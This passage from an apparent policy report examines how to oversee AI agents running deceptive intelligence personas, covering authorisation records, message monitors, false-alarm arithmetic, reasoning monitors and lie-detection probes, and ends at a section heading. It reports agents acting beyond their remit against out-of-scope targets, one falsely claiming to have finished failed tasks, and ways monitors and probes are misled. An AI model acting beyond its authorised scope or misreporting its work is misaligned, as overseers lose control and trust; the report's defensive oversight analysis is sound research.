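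Each operation would have a named Responsible Officer, such as a CIA chief of station or the head of an FBI field office, who would answer for whatever the AI did. A second human, the Digital CI (counterintelligence) Officer, would look for signs that a hostile service was watching or manipulating the operation, and would have to approve every recruitment. Justice Department lawyers would review the planned deceptions once in advance, for example to check that no persona illegally impersonates an official. SCSP would also forbid the AI to recruit Americans or officials of allied countries without higher approval.

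A chief of station can accept responsibility for hundreds of conversations but cannot read them all. SCSP expects a single case officer to oversee dozens at once. Investigators can therefore question the named officer after a failure, but the monitor would have to do most of the checking before then.

### Seven fields

Together, the police rules, the military rules and SCSP's proposals cover most of what a monitor needs to know. The table sorts their contents into seven fields, filled in for Nora Weiss, the invented freight consultant whose agent is seeking information about cargoes that evade sanctions.

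| Field | Entry in Nora's record | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted outsiders | Three named managers, and the accounts each of them uses | The account that will receive the message |
| Purpose | To learn which cargoes evade sanctions and who arranges them | Whether the message plausibly serves this purpose |
| Channels | One networking site and one e-mail address | The route the message takes |
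| Cover claims | Works for a fictitious consultancy; ten years in freight; lives in Rotterdam | Every statement about Nora or her firm |
| Releasable facts | Published freight rates and news; nothing from the agency's files | Every true statement that is not already public |
| Promises and payments | Up to €400 for a market report and €1,200 in all for each manager; no protection, and no help with visas or jobs | Every offer, and the running total |
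| Reporting duties | Within a day, report every offer, every request for help and every new person | The agent's reports against its messages |

Some of these checks are much easier than others. Software can compare an account name or a channel with a list and be right almost every time. Deciding whether a friendly question about a manager's holiday serves the persona's purpose takes judgement. Someone must also have cleared the releasable facts beforehand, which is a large job.

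Even the list of outsiders is not fully reliable, because the monitor can identify the account that receives a message but not the person who reads it. It may approve a message to a manager's address when his assistant, or a hostile service, is reading his mail.

Each entry in the record should also expire, as FBI approvals do after six months. For a fast agent, a limit on the number of messages might work better than a time limit. If someone approves an action after the agent has taken it, the monitor should keep the times of both the action and the approval. Otherwise, an unsanctioned contact could later appear to have been approved from the start.

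### Six messages from Nora

Suppose the agent has drafted six messages to one of the approved managers, and the monitor reads each before it goes out.

| Message | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I booked cargo out of Rotterdam for ten years before I joined the consultancy." | Permitted | It is false, but it stays within the approved cover. |
| "We could pay €400 for two pages on who is chartering tankers this month." | Permitted | The offer is within the limit for one report, as long as this manager's total stays below €1,200. |
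| "Your colleague Pavel already sells us reports." | Forbidden | It is an untrue claim about a real person. The approved cover extends only to Nora and her firm. |
| "Fine, I'll write to you on the messaging app you suggested." | Forbidden | The record lists two channels, and the app is neither of them. |
| "My daughter was in hospital all winter, so I know how worried you must be." | Undecided | The approvals cover Nora's career but not her family, and have no entry on using a target's private worries. |
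| "If this ever gets you into trouble, I won't forget who helped me." | Undecided | It names no benefit, but a frightened manager could take it as a promise of protection, which the record rules out. |

The monitor can judge the permitted and forbidden messages by finding the right entry, though for the payment it also needs a record of the agent's earlier offers. Pavel could lose his job or his freedom because of the claim about him. Under the FBI's guidelines, an officer would need headquarters' approval to make that claim.

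Agreeing to use the messaging app might take the conversation out of the log, even though it sounds harmless. This would be a good moment for a human to step in, as the officer in SCSP's story did when ALMOND offered a secure way to talk.

The two undecided messages are the ones most likely to build trust. Nobody who drew up Nora's record could have foreseen that a manager would mention a sick child. The Home Office code recognises that a source has to react to events and protect a cover, and may therefore do things that the authorisation did not envisage but that are incidental to what it allows. By that standard, the agent can probably say that Nora has a daughter. Whether it may use an invented illness to get closer to a worried father is a separate question, and depends more on the tactic of exploiting his worry than on the false statement itself.

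Unlike an officer in a room, an agent that works by text can wait before it replies. Few people are alarmed if a consultant takes three hours to answer, so the monitor can hold a message it cannot decide on until a human has looked at it. But if 300 conversations each produce ten messages a day and the monitor cannot decide on one in 20, somebody has to read 150 messages a day, which takes more than 12 hours at five minutes each. That workload would create pressure to write broader approvals.

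### Too narrow or too broad

A record that authorises too few contacts can ruin the operation. Suppose a manager e-mails to introduce Nora, the agent's consultant persona, to his colleague Ilse, who schedules the ships. Ilse is not on the list of authorised contacts, so the agent cannot answer her, and the manager wonders why Nora is ignoring her. Overseers who see this happen a few times may stop taking the list seriously.

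A record can also be too broad. The Home Office gives the example of an authorisation that covers "Mr X and his close associates". If Mr X introduces the source to Mr A, a close associate, the source may pursue that relationship too, but the next review has to add Mr A by name. An officer can apply this with common sense, but an agent intent on getting information could treat almost anyone as a close associate. If Nora's record allowed "whatever is needed to maintain rapport", the monitor could hardly object to anything short of a threat.

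A possible compromise combines the British review with the FBI's 30-day rule. The agent could exchange courtesies with anyone a manager introduces, but would have to report the name within a day and stop after, say, five messages unless a human had added that person to the list. A second short list could name tactics, such as exploiting grief, illness or romance, that the agent may never use without permission. The record would still have gaps, but an agent could do less in them before somebody noticed.

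The incidents of 2026 suggest that agents may treat such gaps as permission. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering, and Anthropic had not stated in its prompts which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. It almost never questioned this assumption. A persona agent could similarly assume that Ilse is a permitted target because the manager introduced them.

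Telling the agent more about its limits would help. The FBI and the Home Office both require someone to explain the limits to the officer or source beforehand, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But clear limits may not be enough. Anthropic later built simulated exercises, including one whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to act against out-of-scope parties. In a replication of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how much these rates mean, partly because the exercises really were simulations.

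AISI concluded that evaluators should assume a capable model may act beyond its remit, and should limit in advance how far it can go. For a persona, this means the system that sends the messages should enforce the limits and, by default, hold any message that no entry covers. That would stop a message to an unlisted account, whatever the agent believed about the account. It would not stop a message about the invented daughter, which would go to an approved manager through an approved channel.

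### Who may read the traffic

The authorisation record helps oversight only if somebody can compare it with what the agent sent. In an intelligence service, very few people may be able to do that. SCSP wants agencies to treat the model and its logs as sensitive compartments, open only to approved people among those with a security clearance. It has good reason, because the logs would show a hostile service exactly who has been talking to the persona. SCSP considers that exposure, or an adversary manipulating the AI, the worst possible outcome.

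Deniability makes the problem worse, because a government that may one day want to deny a persona has a motive to keep few documents linking the two. Outsiders can then establish little. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, for example, DiResta (2026) found that a Pentagon contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, was paying for advertisements for seven foreign-language or regional news sites that disclosed their American military backing vaguely or not at all. But she could not determine who had approved the work or under which contract. These sites did not appear to rely on fake personas for promotion, and their approvals may be in order inside the Pentagon, but outsiders cannot check them.

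Outsiders have had more success with clumsier operations. In 2022 DiResta and colleagues analysed well over 100 Pentagon-linked accounts, some of them fake personas, that Twitter and Meta had taken down. A month later, according to the Washington Post, the Pentagon ordered a broad review of its clandestine influence work. DiResta writes that the concern was partly that fake personas could damage American credibility even when the information was true. Researchers could find those accounts because the accounts posted in public, but they would have had no way to read private messages between an agent and a shipping manager.

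SCSP proposes that if the AI turns out to have been talking to an American of no intelligence interest, the agency should purge or mask the records, as it would in a human operation. This protects the American's privacy, but if the agent was never allowed to write to that person, a purge would also destroy the proof that it did. Masking is better because the log could omit the name but keep the time, the channel and the rule the agent broke. How long records are kept also matters. Anthropic could find its January incident months later only because it still had the transcripts.

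The monitor may be run by people who want the operation to produce results. In the FBI, the head of the field office both approves an operation and reviews the officer's conduct. In the military, the commander whose unit writes a series is the first to approve it. SCSP's Responsible Officer would probably be the station chief, who also wants recruitments. These people know the operation well, which makes them good reviewers in some respects. But a unit that is short of results will be tempted to set a high threshold for how suspicious a message must be before the monitor holds it. No public case shows a unit doing this with an AI persona, though human officers have abused contacts that their superiors had approved.

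The Digital CI Officer would only partly solve this. He would look for hostile intelligence services, so he might notice that a manager was a dangle but pay little attention to a vague promise of protection. He would also presumably work for the same agency. When a source is a child, the Home Office wants clear separation between the people who run the investigation and those who authorise and manage the source. Overseers of AI personas could reasonably ask for the same separation.

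### An independent reviewer

A stronger safeguard would be a reviewer with full clearance who does not report to the unit that runs the persona. The reviewer would have continuous access to the original log and the authorisation record, and could suspend the persona but not direct it.

Several existing arrangements come close. Justice Department lawyers sit on the FBI's undercover committee. The department's *Proposed Revisions To The Attorney General Guidelines*, which concern the FBI's confidential human sources, would make explicit that the department's national security lawyers can ask for information about any source at any time and that the FBI must provide it promptly. In Britain, an authority that allows a source to commit crimes must notify a judicial commissioner. Anthropic has agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR, though METR's investigation is limited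 and covers incidents that have already happened.

SCSP suggests outside scrutiny through surprise inspections, classified audits by a body such as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and notice to Congress when agencies use autonomous AI systems in operations. These might reveal a pattern of abuse over a year. The main argument for also giving the reviewer live access is that an agent can make an improper promise in an afternoon, and the manager may have acted on it by the next audit.

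The main argument against outside review is that each additional reader of the log gives a hostile service another person to recruit or another computer to break into. A leak could mean prison or death for the people in the log. An outside reviewer may also misjudge an operation and suspend a persona at the wrong moment, and the sudden silence could frighten a source or draw attention to him.

A service can reduce the danger of leaks without shutting the reviewer out. It could let him read the logs only on its premises. An automated monitor could check every conversation and show him the ones it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The service could also replace names in the logs with codes that match the authorisation record, so that he could see that "manager 2" was listed there without knowing who that was. But then he would be less likely to notice if manager 2's account began to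 sound like somebody else.

Agencies that followed SCSP's advice would already accept some of this risk for other reasons. SCSP proposes having outside academics and hackers test the system, and reusing transcripts, anonymised where necessary, to improve the model. If developers can read conversations to make the agent more persuasive, it is hard to argue that secrecy prevents one more cleared person from checking whether the agent kept to its approvals.

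The balance differs between personas. If an agent helps to handle a single source inside a hostile ministry, another reader adds real danger, and the service's own officers can read every line. An independent reviewer should start where agents hold hundreds of early conversations, mostly with people who will never become sources. A leak there would usually do less harm to each person, and the service's own officers cannot keep up with the messages.

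## Why authorised deception makes detection harder

A reviewer who reads only the conversations a monitor flags will waste most of their time if few of the flags are correct. The share that are correct depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms and how rare unsanctioned contact is. Authorised lying tends to cause more false alarms without making real cases more common.

### Bayes' rule for an alarm

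The false-alarm rate is the share of sanctioned messages that a monitor wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all messages that are in fact unsanctioned. If b is the base rate, d the share of unsanctioned messages that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged message really is unsanctioned:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a service's personas send 200,000 messages a month, 20 of which are unsanctioned. A monitor that catches 90% of the unsanctioned messages would flag 18 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 2,000 sanctioned messages, so fewer than one in 100 alarms would be real.

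Now suppose the monitor's developers built it using ordinary honest traffic, in which people seldom invent an employer or steer a stranger towards a private topic. Nora Weiss's agent does both with approval. If this behaviour raises the false-alarm rate to 20%, the same 18 true alarms will be mixed in with about 40,000 false ones. The table includes a much better monitor for comparison and assumes a person needs five minutes to check each alarm.

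| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Reading time a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 18 | 20 | 47% | 3 hours |
| 1% | 18 | about 2,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 20% | 18 | about 40,000 | 0.04% | 3,335 hours |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did the same arithmetic for computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, catching 70% of the intruders' records instead of all of them would lower that share only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems far more than the catch rate does.

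The 20% in the example is invented, but rates of that size do occur. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested models that watch groups of AI agents for early signs of failure. On runs where nothing went wrong, the paper's own trained model raised a false alarm 2% of the time, GPT-4.1 86% and a small open model 98%. These models were checking for mistakes and the rates are per run, so the figures are only a rough guide to false alarms when checking messages for misconduct.

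*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) provides more direct evidence that permitted behaviour can set off an alarm. In its experiments, an AI agent held a secret that its operator had told it never to share, and a second agent pressed for it over as many as 20 rounds. Before each output, a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, estimated whether the agent was about to reveal the secret. In further runs on one of the two models, some agents had permission to share it. The probe flagged nearly every disclosure that came straight after the agent had read the secret, whether or not it was permitted. At other times, it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. That difference may not reflect permission, because nobody had pressed the agents that were allowed to share.

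### How rare the real cases are

One in 10,000 is a plausible base rate for some kinds of wrongdoing. Fraud made up about 0.01% of card payments in Cyprus in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) put fraud in the European Economic Area at about 0.002% of the total value of all kinds of payment.

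Spies inside a security agency may be rarer still. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. It also described a hypothetical agency with 20 serious violators among 10,000 employees. A test that caught 16 of them would wrongly implicate about 1,600 innocent employees, even if it were more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be in practice. The council thought careless disclosure of secrets was probably much more common than espionage. If AI agents are similar, a monitor will encounter many more over-eager mistakes than deliberate betrayals.

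But AI agents may misbehave more often than bank customers or intelligence officers do. AISI's agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, though under unusual test conditions. If 1% of a service's messages were unsanctioned, and a monitor caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, almost half of its alerts would be correct. At that rate, the service would have 2,000 unsanctioned messages a month.

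Banks also learn about fraud their software missed when customers notice missing money and complain. The overseers of a persona get no such complaints, so they have to estimate the base rate of unsanctioned contact from what their own monitor catches.

### Relative entropy and Stein's lemma

Relative entropy measures how far one pattern of behaviour differs from another, for somebody who has to tell them apart from samples. Let P stand for the pattern of unsanctioned traffic and Q for the pattern of sanctioned traffic. For each thing x that the monitor might observe, divide its probability under P by its probability under Q and take the logarithm. Then average the results, weighting each by how often it occurs in unsanctioned traffic:

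D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

D is zero if the two patterns are identical, and infinite if unsanctioned traffic includes an event that never occurs in sanctioned traffic. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose the only clue is whether the agent asks to move to another channel, which it does in 30% of unsanctioned conversations and 5% of sanctioned ones. A request is six times as likely in an unsanctioned conversation, so it adds ln 6, or 1.792 nats, to the evidence against the agent. A conversation without a request subtracts 0.305 nats. Over many unsanctioned conversations, the evidence grows by an average of 0.3 × 1.792 − 0.7 × 0.305, or 0.324 nats per conversation.

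Now suppose the mission routinely moves promising contacts to safer channels, so that 20% of sanctioned conversations include a request to move. The divergence falls to 0.028 nats, even though the agent's unsanctioned conversations haven't changed.

Stein's lemma, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* proves, turns these figures into an amount of evidence. Suppose the monitor has n independent conversations from one agent, either all sanctioned or all unsanctioned, and must catch a fixed share of the unsanctioned batches, such as 90%. As n grows, the lowest false-alarm probability it can achieve shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the divergence between the two patterns. Each further conversation therefore cuts the chance of a false alarm by about 28% when the divergence is 0.324, but by only about 3% when it is 0.028.

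For a false-alarm probability near 1 in 10,000, n must be about ln(10,000)/D. That gives roughly 28 conversations in the easier case and 327 in the harder one, so the authorised requests increase the number of conversations needed by a factor of about 11. These first-order figures are somewhat optimistic. By direct calculation, 28 conversations in the easier case would catch a little under two-thirds of the unsanctioned batches, and catching 90% would take about 45.

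Few personas will have 327 conversations with outsiders, and an agent that makes one side deal may behave perfectly in every other conversation. The monitor also has to know both patterns in advance, but with 20 unsanctioned messages a month, the 30% figure would be little better than a guess. So a clue this common in sanctioned traffic is weak evidence by itself. Relative entropy also limits how reliably anyone can detect a hidden message.

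### Comparing a persona with its own approvals

The 20% is an average over the whole mission. Some personas may move their contacts to another channel, but Nora's record allows only one networking site and one e-mail address. If the monitor compares her only with what her own record permits, there should be almost no sanctioned requests to move. Suppose it still detects one in 1% of her sanctioned conversations, because it sometimes mistakes a remark about a phone call for such a request. The divergence rises to 0.778 nats, and to first order about 12 conversations are enough, instead of 327. If she sends a message through an unlisted app, one observation is enough, provided the log is accurate.

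The same comparison would remove many of the 40,000 false alarms, because the monitor would no longer flag approved cover claims such as Nora's job at the consultancy. But the monitor would still have to judge what is normal for messages the approvals don't cover, such as the one about her daughter's illness.

A detector could use the persona's past conversations as a baseline for those messages. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a similar approach on agents handling airline tasks. When the researchers changed a setting to make an agent's output more varied, their failure detector got worse if it kept using the agent's old runs as a reference. Its performance recovered when it used new runs from the changed agent. The test covered only 150 changed runs and looked for failures rather than forbidden contact. Still, a persona's traffic will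 shift whenever the service updates the model or a relationship moves from small talk to recruitment, so an old baseline could cause a burst of false alarms.

Updating the baseline is also risky. Axelsson mentions that an attacker can gradually train a self-learning detector to treat misuse as normal. An agent could do the same unintentionally if its promises became slightly bolder each month and the service added every conversation to the baseline. Overseers should therefore add only conversations that somebody has checked against the authorisation record.

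### Judging whole conversations

A monitor that scores each message separately misses most of the information in a conversation. A question about a manager's brother means little on its own, but more if the manager later thanks Nora for her help with the visa and a cargo list arrives the next day.

Judging whole conversations also raises the base rate. Suppose the 200,000 messages belong to 4,000 conversations of 50 messages each, and the 20 unsanctioned messages fall in 10 of those conversations. The base rate is then 1 in 400 conversations. If the monitor catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the reviewer gets nine true alarms and about 40 false ones, which is manageable.

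The 1% false-alarm rate has to apply to the whole conversation. If the monitor kept a 1% rate for each message and flagged any conversation that contained a flagged message, it would flag about 39% of sanctioned conversations, assuming the errors were independent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the probability that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. *CURA* (2026) does something similar for agents that operate a computer. It adds up evidence during a run and sets the alarm threshold so that no more than a chosen share of normal runs will ever reach it. It gave a median of 31 steps' warning. It drew its evidence from the agent's behaviour. The agent's own reports would have been unreliable, because it ended 90% of its failed runs by claiming to have finished the task.

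The stricter standard misses more cases. With a threshold set for single outputs, Raghav's probe caught 82% of the outputs that leaked the secret, but it also flagged something in 59% of the runs where the agent never leaked. When Raghav tightened the threshold so that the probe flagged only about one in 20 of those runs, it caught 26% of the runs that did leak. A test that combined evidence across the run might do better than one that waits for a single extreme score, but if the evidence builds slowly, it can reach the threshold after the agent has named the customs official.

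### Combining evidence, and where independence fails

Combining different kinds of evidence can make up for the weakness of each, because the relative entropies of independent clues add up. Suppose a second check compares the agent's reports with its messages, catching 90% of unsanctioned cases and wrongly flagging 1% of sanctioned ones. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, requiring both to agree leaves 16 true alarms and about 20 false ones in the original example, down from 18 and 2,000 with the first monitor alone. When authorised deception raises the first monitor's false alarms to 40,000, the second check reduces them to about 400.

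Clues with the same cause shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. A persona whose approved cover is a nervous dissident will ask for secrecy, suggest an encrypted app and write at odd hours. A monitor that treats these as three independent signs of a side deal will greatly overestimate the chance of one. Messages within a conversation also resemble one another, so 50 messages from one persona to one manager provide much less evidence than 50 unrelated observations. A hundred personas that run on the same model and instructions may share the same harmless habit and set off a hundred false alarms together.

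Two monitors that read the same text are likely to miss the same things. Raghav stopped a run only when a second detector, which read the same conversation as text, agreed with the probe. The best pairing caught nine of 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10. A second check would be more useful if it drew on different evidence, such as payment records or the agent's report to its officer. But if that report only summarises the same misleading conversation, the two checks are less independent than they look.

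### Review capacity and the cost of acting

One full-time reviewer could just about read the 2,000 alarms that a 1% false-alarm rate produces. At 20%, the service would need more than 20 reviewers. A single reviewer picking alarms at random would read about 5% of them and probably see only one of the 18 real cases, so the monitor's nominal catch rate of 90% would fall below 5% in practice. Ranking the alarms by how suspicious they are would help, unless authorised deception fills the top of the list.

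Reviewers may also stop believing the alarms well before they run out of time. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people overseeing a model. Axelsson found no evidence on how intrusion-detection operators cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations, ships and paper mills suggested that most operators lose faith if half the alarms are false. Persona reviewers might be more patient, since finding breaches is their whole job. But at 2,000 false alarms for 18 true ones, about 99% of the alarms they review would be false.

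Acting on an alarm has drawbacks beyond the reading time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where responding to every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the system useless. It studies policies for how long to wait before responding. For a persona, waiting means holding the reply until somebody has checked it.

With 18 true alarms and 2,000 false ones, holding every flagged message makes sense only if the harm prevented in a real case is more than about 111 times the harm done by a needless delay. With 40,000 false alarms, the ratio has to exceed about 2,200. Delaying a message about freight rates by three hours does almost no harm, and disclosing the customs official's name could get him killed, so a hold might be justified even at the higher ratio. Shutting the persona down is much harder to justify on an alarm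 alone.

Sudden silence can do damage. A manager who has just handed over a cargo list may panic if Nora stops answering, and start deleting files or confide in a colleague. If a hostile service already suspects her, a break in the correspondence may confirm that somebody is supervising it. A source who writes that his employer has been asking about her may need advice that evening. An automatic hold is dangerous in these cases, so the alarm should bring in a human officer at once.

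The service can prepare gentler responses in advance. It could approve a short message saying that Nora is travelling and will write on Thursday, if her record covers the claim. It could let routine conversation continue while blocking new offers and cutting off the agent's access to sensitive files. Raghav suggests a lenient threshold for sending an output to a reviewer who has different information, and a much stricter one for stopping the agent. The strict threshold would miss most leaks, so this works only if the reviewers can keep up with the outputs sent to them under the lenient one.

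Polygraph screening shows the harm that treating an alarm as proof of guilt can do. The National Research Council describes a period when the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years, and badly hurt morale. The Council agreed with a commission on FBI security that no one should be penalised on a polygraph result alone. It was equally worried that officials regarded anyone who passed as cleared. It can be just as misleading to assume that a message is harmless because a monitor didn't flag it. Most unflagged messages are harmless because nearly all messages are, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would also be right about 9,999 times in 10,000.

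### Testing with planted cases

Overseers can measure false alarms fairly easily because sanctioned messages are plentiful, but they should measure them on conversations that were not used to build the monitor. Raghav set the probe's threshold using its own training runs, aiming to flag about 5% of runs without a leak. In the test, the probe flagged 29% of such runs.

Misses are much harder to measure. In the invented example, the monitor misses two messages a month among the roughly 198,000 it does not flag. An auditor who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding either one. Random audits can reveal a common problem, such as a cover claim that nobody approved, but they are very unlikely to catch misses this rare.

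A service can instead plant test cases. Staff write unsanctioned messages, add them to the stream the monitor reads, and count how many it misses. A separate block has to keep these messages from reaching real outsiders. Some should also go to the human reviewers unlabelled, because a tired reviewer can dismiss a message that the monitor correctly flagged.

Small tests support only weak conclusions about a monitor's miss rate. A monitor that misses 10% of cases would still catch all 30 planted cases about 4% of the time, so a perfect score rules out only miss rates above roughly 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 catches in a row. If the monitor missed three of the 30, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

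Real cases add little to an estimate of how many a monitor misses. A service that catches 18 in a month can't tell whether there were 20 or 40, and those 18 are all cases its current monitor can detect. The service should keep them for later tests, but testing on them alone would make any similar monitor look excellent.

These figures all assume that the planted cases resemble real ones and are independent of one another. Thirty versions of the visa promise with different names are closer to one case than to 30. Staff also tend to write the breaches they can imagine, and few people would have imagined an agent inventing a German engineer to vouch for its own code. A service could borrow from the incidents of 2026, ask people outside the unit to write some of the cases, and spread them across disclosures, channels, promises and contact with other agents. It should report a separate miss rate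 for each kind, even though each will be more uncertain than the total. A monitor that catches every forbidden channel but only half the improper promises would look respectable on average, even though it would miss half of the promises like the one Nora made to protect the manager.

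## Reading messages, reasoning and model internals

When the agent behind Nora Weiss tells a shipping manager that she has spent ten years in freight, a monitor can examine the message, the reasoning the agent wrote beforehand, or the model's internal activity during writing. Any of these may reveal that the statement is false. But the approval that makes the lie acceptable is in the authorisation record, so the monitor must check that too.

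### What each monitor reads

A classifier of messages and actions takes a proposed step, usually with some of what came before it, and returns a verdict or a score. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has one in its auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier reviews each tool call (an action the agent tries to take on a computer) before it runs. Safe actions go ahead, but if the classifier blocks a risky one, the agent looks for another approach, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A persona's monitor could similarly hold a message to a manager before it is sent.

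Chain-of-thought monitoring uses a second language model to read the agent's reasoning and flag problems. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), for example, used a monitor to judge whether a hint in the prompt had determined a model's answer. The monitor read the prompt, all of the reasoning and the final answer, then returned a yes-or-no decision and a score from 0 to 1.

A model's reasoning can reveal what its messages leave out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor limited to final answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. The paper suggests flagging any divergence between reasoning and answer. That rule would suit the agent's reports to its officer, which ought to match its reasoning,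 but it would be useless for Nora's messages to managers, because the agent may be reasoning about sanctions while writing as Nora about freight rates.

A probe reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and returns a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Its developers set the weights using examples labelled, for example, as honest or deceptive. A probe doesn't depend on the agent explaining itself, but overseers need access to the model's internals, which a service that rents its model from another company may not have.

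### Lie detection under role-play

Most probes for lying come from work on ordinary assistants, so it is unclear how well they would work on an agent that plays a character all day. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They gave the models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict known facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

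For each persona, the researchers used about 100 yes-or-no questions, which an automated system based on Claude Opus 4.8 had developed from a few written by people. Each model answered every question once in character and once as a helpful assistant. They kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly as assistants and wrongly in character, which left 8,916 responses. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if it matched the persona's beliefs.

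They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But this test was too easy, because a probe could succeed just by noticing the persona prompt, which appeared only with false answers. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the persona prompt. They also built three tests for cues that often accompany truth in training data:

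- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, so the false answer became the more probable one.
- Persona belief: the model played a character who privately held a false belief but had no instruction to express it.
- Compliance: the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer had them.

The table gives some of the results for Llama. It covers eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and the researchers' own.

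| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, without chat formatting | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
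| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Yes and no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| The new probe: simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

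Every earlier probe failed at least one test for spurious cues. On the compliance test, all but one tended to rate a wrong answer that followed the prompt's instructions as more truthful than a correct answer that didn't. The new probe's training data included questions where the prompt instructed the model to answer incorrectly, so following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. Its perfect compliance score is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 under the persona prompt is more informative, and it also scored at least 0.900 on both Gemma models.

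These may not be the only misleading cues. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three cue tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. The experiments also used single questions, whereas a persona agent may spend months in one conversation.

A probe that tracks compliance would tend to pass an approved cover story as honest, which could help with monitoring a persona. But because it would be responding to obedience in general, it would also tend to pass an agent that followed an instruction a hostile manager had planted in a document.

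### What the training labels teach

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game that resembles a persona agent's work. A model receives a secret value, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained one set of probes only on exchanges with allies, and another on exchanges with both allies and rivals.

In exchanges with allies, the true value is always the same as the answer the game requires, so a probe trained only on these exchanges gets the same labels whether it is learning the true value or the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for detecting the true value and for detecting the required answer must add up to 1.

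Jayabahu rewarded a version of Gemma-2-9B for playing well, and the model lied to the rival in every evaluated exchange. At the model's final layer, a probe trained only on exchanges with the ally averaged 0.006 on these exchanges over three training runs. A probe trained on exchanges with both the ally and the rival scored 1.000, so the true value could still be read from the model's activations, and the first probe's low score did not mean the model had hidden or lost it.

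The comparison is limited because the better probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which overseers may not have for an agent that nobody has caught lying. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have only read a stored copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on mixed data again reached 1.000, but no model lied as reliably as in the main experiment.

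Jayabahu found that training a separate probe for each persona can create differences that have little to do with the model. Across 14 versions of a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, freshly trained ally-only probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 with rivals, while a single unchanged probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, though both had been perfect on allies. A probe's score on honest exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on lies. Reusing a probe isn't always safer, because some of Jayabahu's failed when moved to the version with the comparison.

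*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists probes that picked up on other misleading cues, namely negation, writing style or deception-related scenarios. It also notes that probes do worse when trained on text the model did not write itself.

### Whether the agent is lying at all

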